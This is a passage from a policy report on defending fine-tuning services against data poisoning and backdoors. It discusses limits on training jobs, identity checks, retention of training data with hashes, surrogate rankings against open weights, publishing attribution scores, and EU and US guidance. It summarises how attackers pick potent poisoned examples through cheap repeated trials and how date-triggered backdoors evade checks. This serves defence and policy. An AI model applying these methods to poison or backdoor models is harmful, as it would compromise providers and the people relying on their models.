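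Customers can also learn from the finished models. The best selection method in Muhamed and colleagues' backdoor experiments used repeated trials of this kind rather than influence scores. Price does little to deter repeated trials, since Qi and colleagues' run with ten examples cost less than 20 cents. Limiting the number of training jobs would therefore protect a closed model more than reporting less precise loss figures would.

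Such limits have to allow for ordinary development, which can look similar. OpenAI advises customers to begin with 50 good examples, check the result and add more if it has improved. A careful customer following this advice would produce a run of small, nearly identical jobs, so such a run justifies extra testing but not an automatic suspension.

A provider's choice of training method also affects how well poison works. Tinker trains only small adapters, and Google's customers choose an adapter size. In *PoisonForge*, poison succeeded far more often with adapters than when training updated every weight. That result covers one type of attack on open models, and training every weight costs more, so providers have reason to run their own comparison before changing methods.

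### Identity checks and records

Checking customers' identities makes attackers easier to trace and less able to return under another name after a suspension, but it does not make poisoned data less effective. The burden falls on small companies, students and independent researchers, who may have no institution to vouch for them. A provider could reduce this burden by asking for more evidence only when a customer wants a stronger model, many training runs or detailed outputs.

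Logging helps after something has gone wrong. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes what the company records when customers use certain models. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS generally keeps all inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, and its staff may review those that an automated classifier flags. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only flagged inputs and outputs. AWS can suspend customers who break the rules or do not answer its questions.

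These rules cover how a model is used, not the data that trained it. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated checks, with no human review, on the use of custom models built with Nova Forge, another Amazon product. Such checks could detect a tuned model that often produces harmful text, but they would have trouble detecting a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

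Thirty days is also short for investigating a backdoor. Bowen et al. and Pallakonda et al. both used dates as triggers, and a trigger date can fall a year or more after training. The provider would still need the training data at that point to trace the cause. Microsoft's safety evaluations record only whether a model passed and do not store the training data for such an investigation.

A provider could keep each training file as long as the tuned model is in use, but customers often upload confidential records. AWS faces a similar conflict over retaining data from ordinary use. It exempts some eligible customers from retention until the end of 2026, and plans to let them store the retained material themselves and control its encryption.

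The same arrangement could work for training data. The customer would hold the file, and the provider would keep a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After an incident, the provider could ask for the file, use the hash to confirm that it is the original, and run attribution on it. A customer who refused would lose access to the model. The provider would see the contents only if there was something to investigate.

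These restrictions don't affect an outside contributor who poisons a customer's data, because the contributor has no account with the provider. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* recommends controlling who can reach training and validation files, encrypting them, and setting up alerts for jailbreak prompts or sensitive information in them. Customers who gather data from many people could also limit how much any one source supplies. Souly and colleagues' results suggest setting that limit as a number of examples rather than a share of the dataset.

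### The open-weights objection

Anyone can download an open model and rank examples with it, so keeping a closed model's gradients secret may seem pointless. How much the secrecy achieves depends on how well rankings transfer. Let g be the attacker's gain from a ranking made on the target model, and t the share of that gain that a surrogate's ranking provides. Then:

gain prevented by withholding gradients = g × (1 − t)

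In Paulo and colleagues' main test, removing the least influential fifth instead of the most influential fifth made a difference of almost 15 percentage points. In one pair of Qwen models, a surrogate's scores recovered about half of such a gap. If that share held in the main test, withholding gradients would cut the attacker's gain of almost 15 points by about seven. If plain poison already achieves the attacker's aim, attribution adds almost no gain for withholding gradients to prevent. The share a surrogate would recover for leading commercial models is unknown.

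The objection applies to more than rankings, because someone who wants a harmful model can fine-tune an open one without encountering a provider's controls. Services such as Tinker let them do this without their own hardware, though a hosted service can at least screen the data and test the model before letting the customer download it.

Once someone has a model's weights, the developer's remedies are mainly legal. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, updated in July 2026, covers the weights the company releases and any modified versions. It prohibits uses such as malicious code and help with weapons of mass destruction, and it forbids users to disable or remove the models' built-in safeguards. These terms may deter a business with a reputation to lose, but they cannot stop an anonymous user from training a private copy.

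Restrictions on a closed model protect abilities that open models do not yet have, and they protect the people who rely on that particular model. Both can be worth protecting. For example, an attacker who wants to compromise a bank's chatbot gains nothing from poisoning a different model at home.

The objection is a good reason to put testing ahead of secrecy. A test of the tuned model works the same way whether the attacker chose examples at random, with a surrogate or with the target's own gradients. Developers of open models should test before release, because they cannot recall the weights afterwards. They can measure how easily a small harmful dataset removes the safety training and consider the result when deciding whether to publish.

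### Code, scores and filtered datasets

Attribution code has many ordinary uses, including choosing training data and finding mislabelled examples. Much of it is already public, including the code Zhang and colleagues released with *DataShield*, so withdrawing it would not remove existing copies. Attackers could also use simpler substitutes, since ordinary text classifiers reproduced part of the benefit in several experiments. Defenders would lose more, because attribution is most useful to them where text classifiers fail.

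Per-example scores for harmful behaviour are riskier to publish than code. An attacker who has the code still needs a model, a pool of data, computing power and some skill, none of which a list of potent examples requires. Such a list can also work on several models, as He and colleagues' harmless-looking examples did. Scores that trace a fact or a writing style to its sources carry no comparable risk.

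Publishing a filtered dataset can indirectly disclose a ranking if the original is public, because anyone can compare the two versions to see what was removed. A crude filter discloses little. Reddy and colleagues' filter removed about 188,000 examples from Tulu 3, including many meant to teach safe behaviour, so the removed data would be of little help in finding the most harmful examples. Removing only the 100 most potent examples would disclose much more. The filter's makers could hide the important examples by also removing some random ones, though they would lose a little useful data.

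The case for openness is strong because many early findings needed correcting. Later tests showed that He and colleagues' gradient ranking often put examples in the wrong order, and that some published methods for choosing poisoned images did no better than random choice. Other researchers could find these errors because they had the methods and the data. Defenders who relied on the original claims would have trusted filters that sometimes did the opposite of what they were meant to do.

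Closed services make such checks harder. OpenAI scheduled its GPT-3.5 Turbo models, including fine-tuned versions, to shut down on October 23, 2026, so researchers can no longer count on repeating the experiments by Qi and colleagues or Souly and colleagues on the same system. Organisations that had never used OpenAI's fine-tuning service also cannot begin testing the service's current safeguards.

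Vetted access could meet part of this need. A tool maker would publish the code, the experimental design and the results for whole groups of examples, and share individual harmful scores with researchers who explain what they want to check. Thinking Machines Lab's policy would allow a similar arrangement for model weights, since its terms apply unless the company has agreed otherwise in writing. Providers could also give outside auditors fine-tuning accounts with more detailed outputs than ordinary customers receive.

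Vetting is slow, favours researchers at well-known institutions, and lets a company refuse access to its critics. An independent panel with published criteria and deadlines would reduce these problems. A developer that does not want to reveal its training data could let auditors submit attribution queries but tell them only the source or category of each influential document. But auditors would then have to trust the developer's calculations, and Yadav and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could manipulate influence scores.

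The evidence so far supports restricting only a narrow range of material, because the gains from ranking have been moderate and uneven. Tool makers should reconsider if a later method produces small sets of poisoned examples that work reliably across models, especially for backdoors that now need about 1,000. Releasing even the code in stages, first to model providers and then to everyone, could then give defenders time to prepare.

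### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance focuses on where data comes from and how developers protect it. NIST's taxonomy is voluntary and describes attacks and defences without setting rules for providers. Its defences against poisoning include cleaning the training data, using training methods that limit the effect of bad examples, and inspecting finished models for backdoors. For datasets collected from the web, it suggests that publishers provide cryptographic hashes so users can check whether the files have changed. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, also recommends tracking the origin of data and verifying it with hashes and digital signatures.

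These measures help against outside contributors who poison a customer's data, but they do little to stop a malicious customer who uploads poisoned data on purpose.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to that case. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories agree to use safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. The code suggests measures such as filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and releasing a model in stages, for instance by first limiting API access to vetted users. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, makers of those systems must also address attacks including data poisoning, where appropriate.
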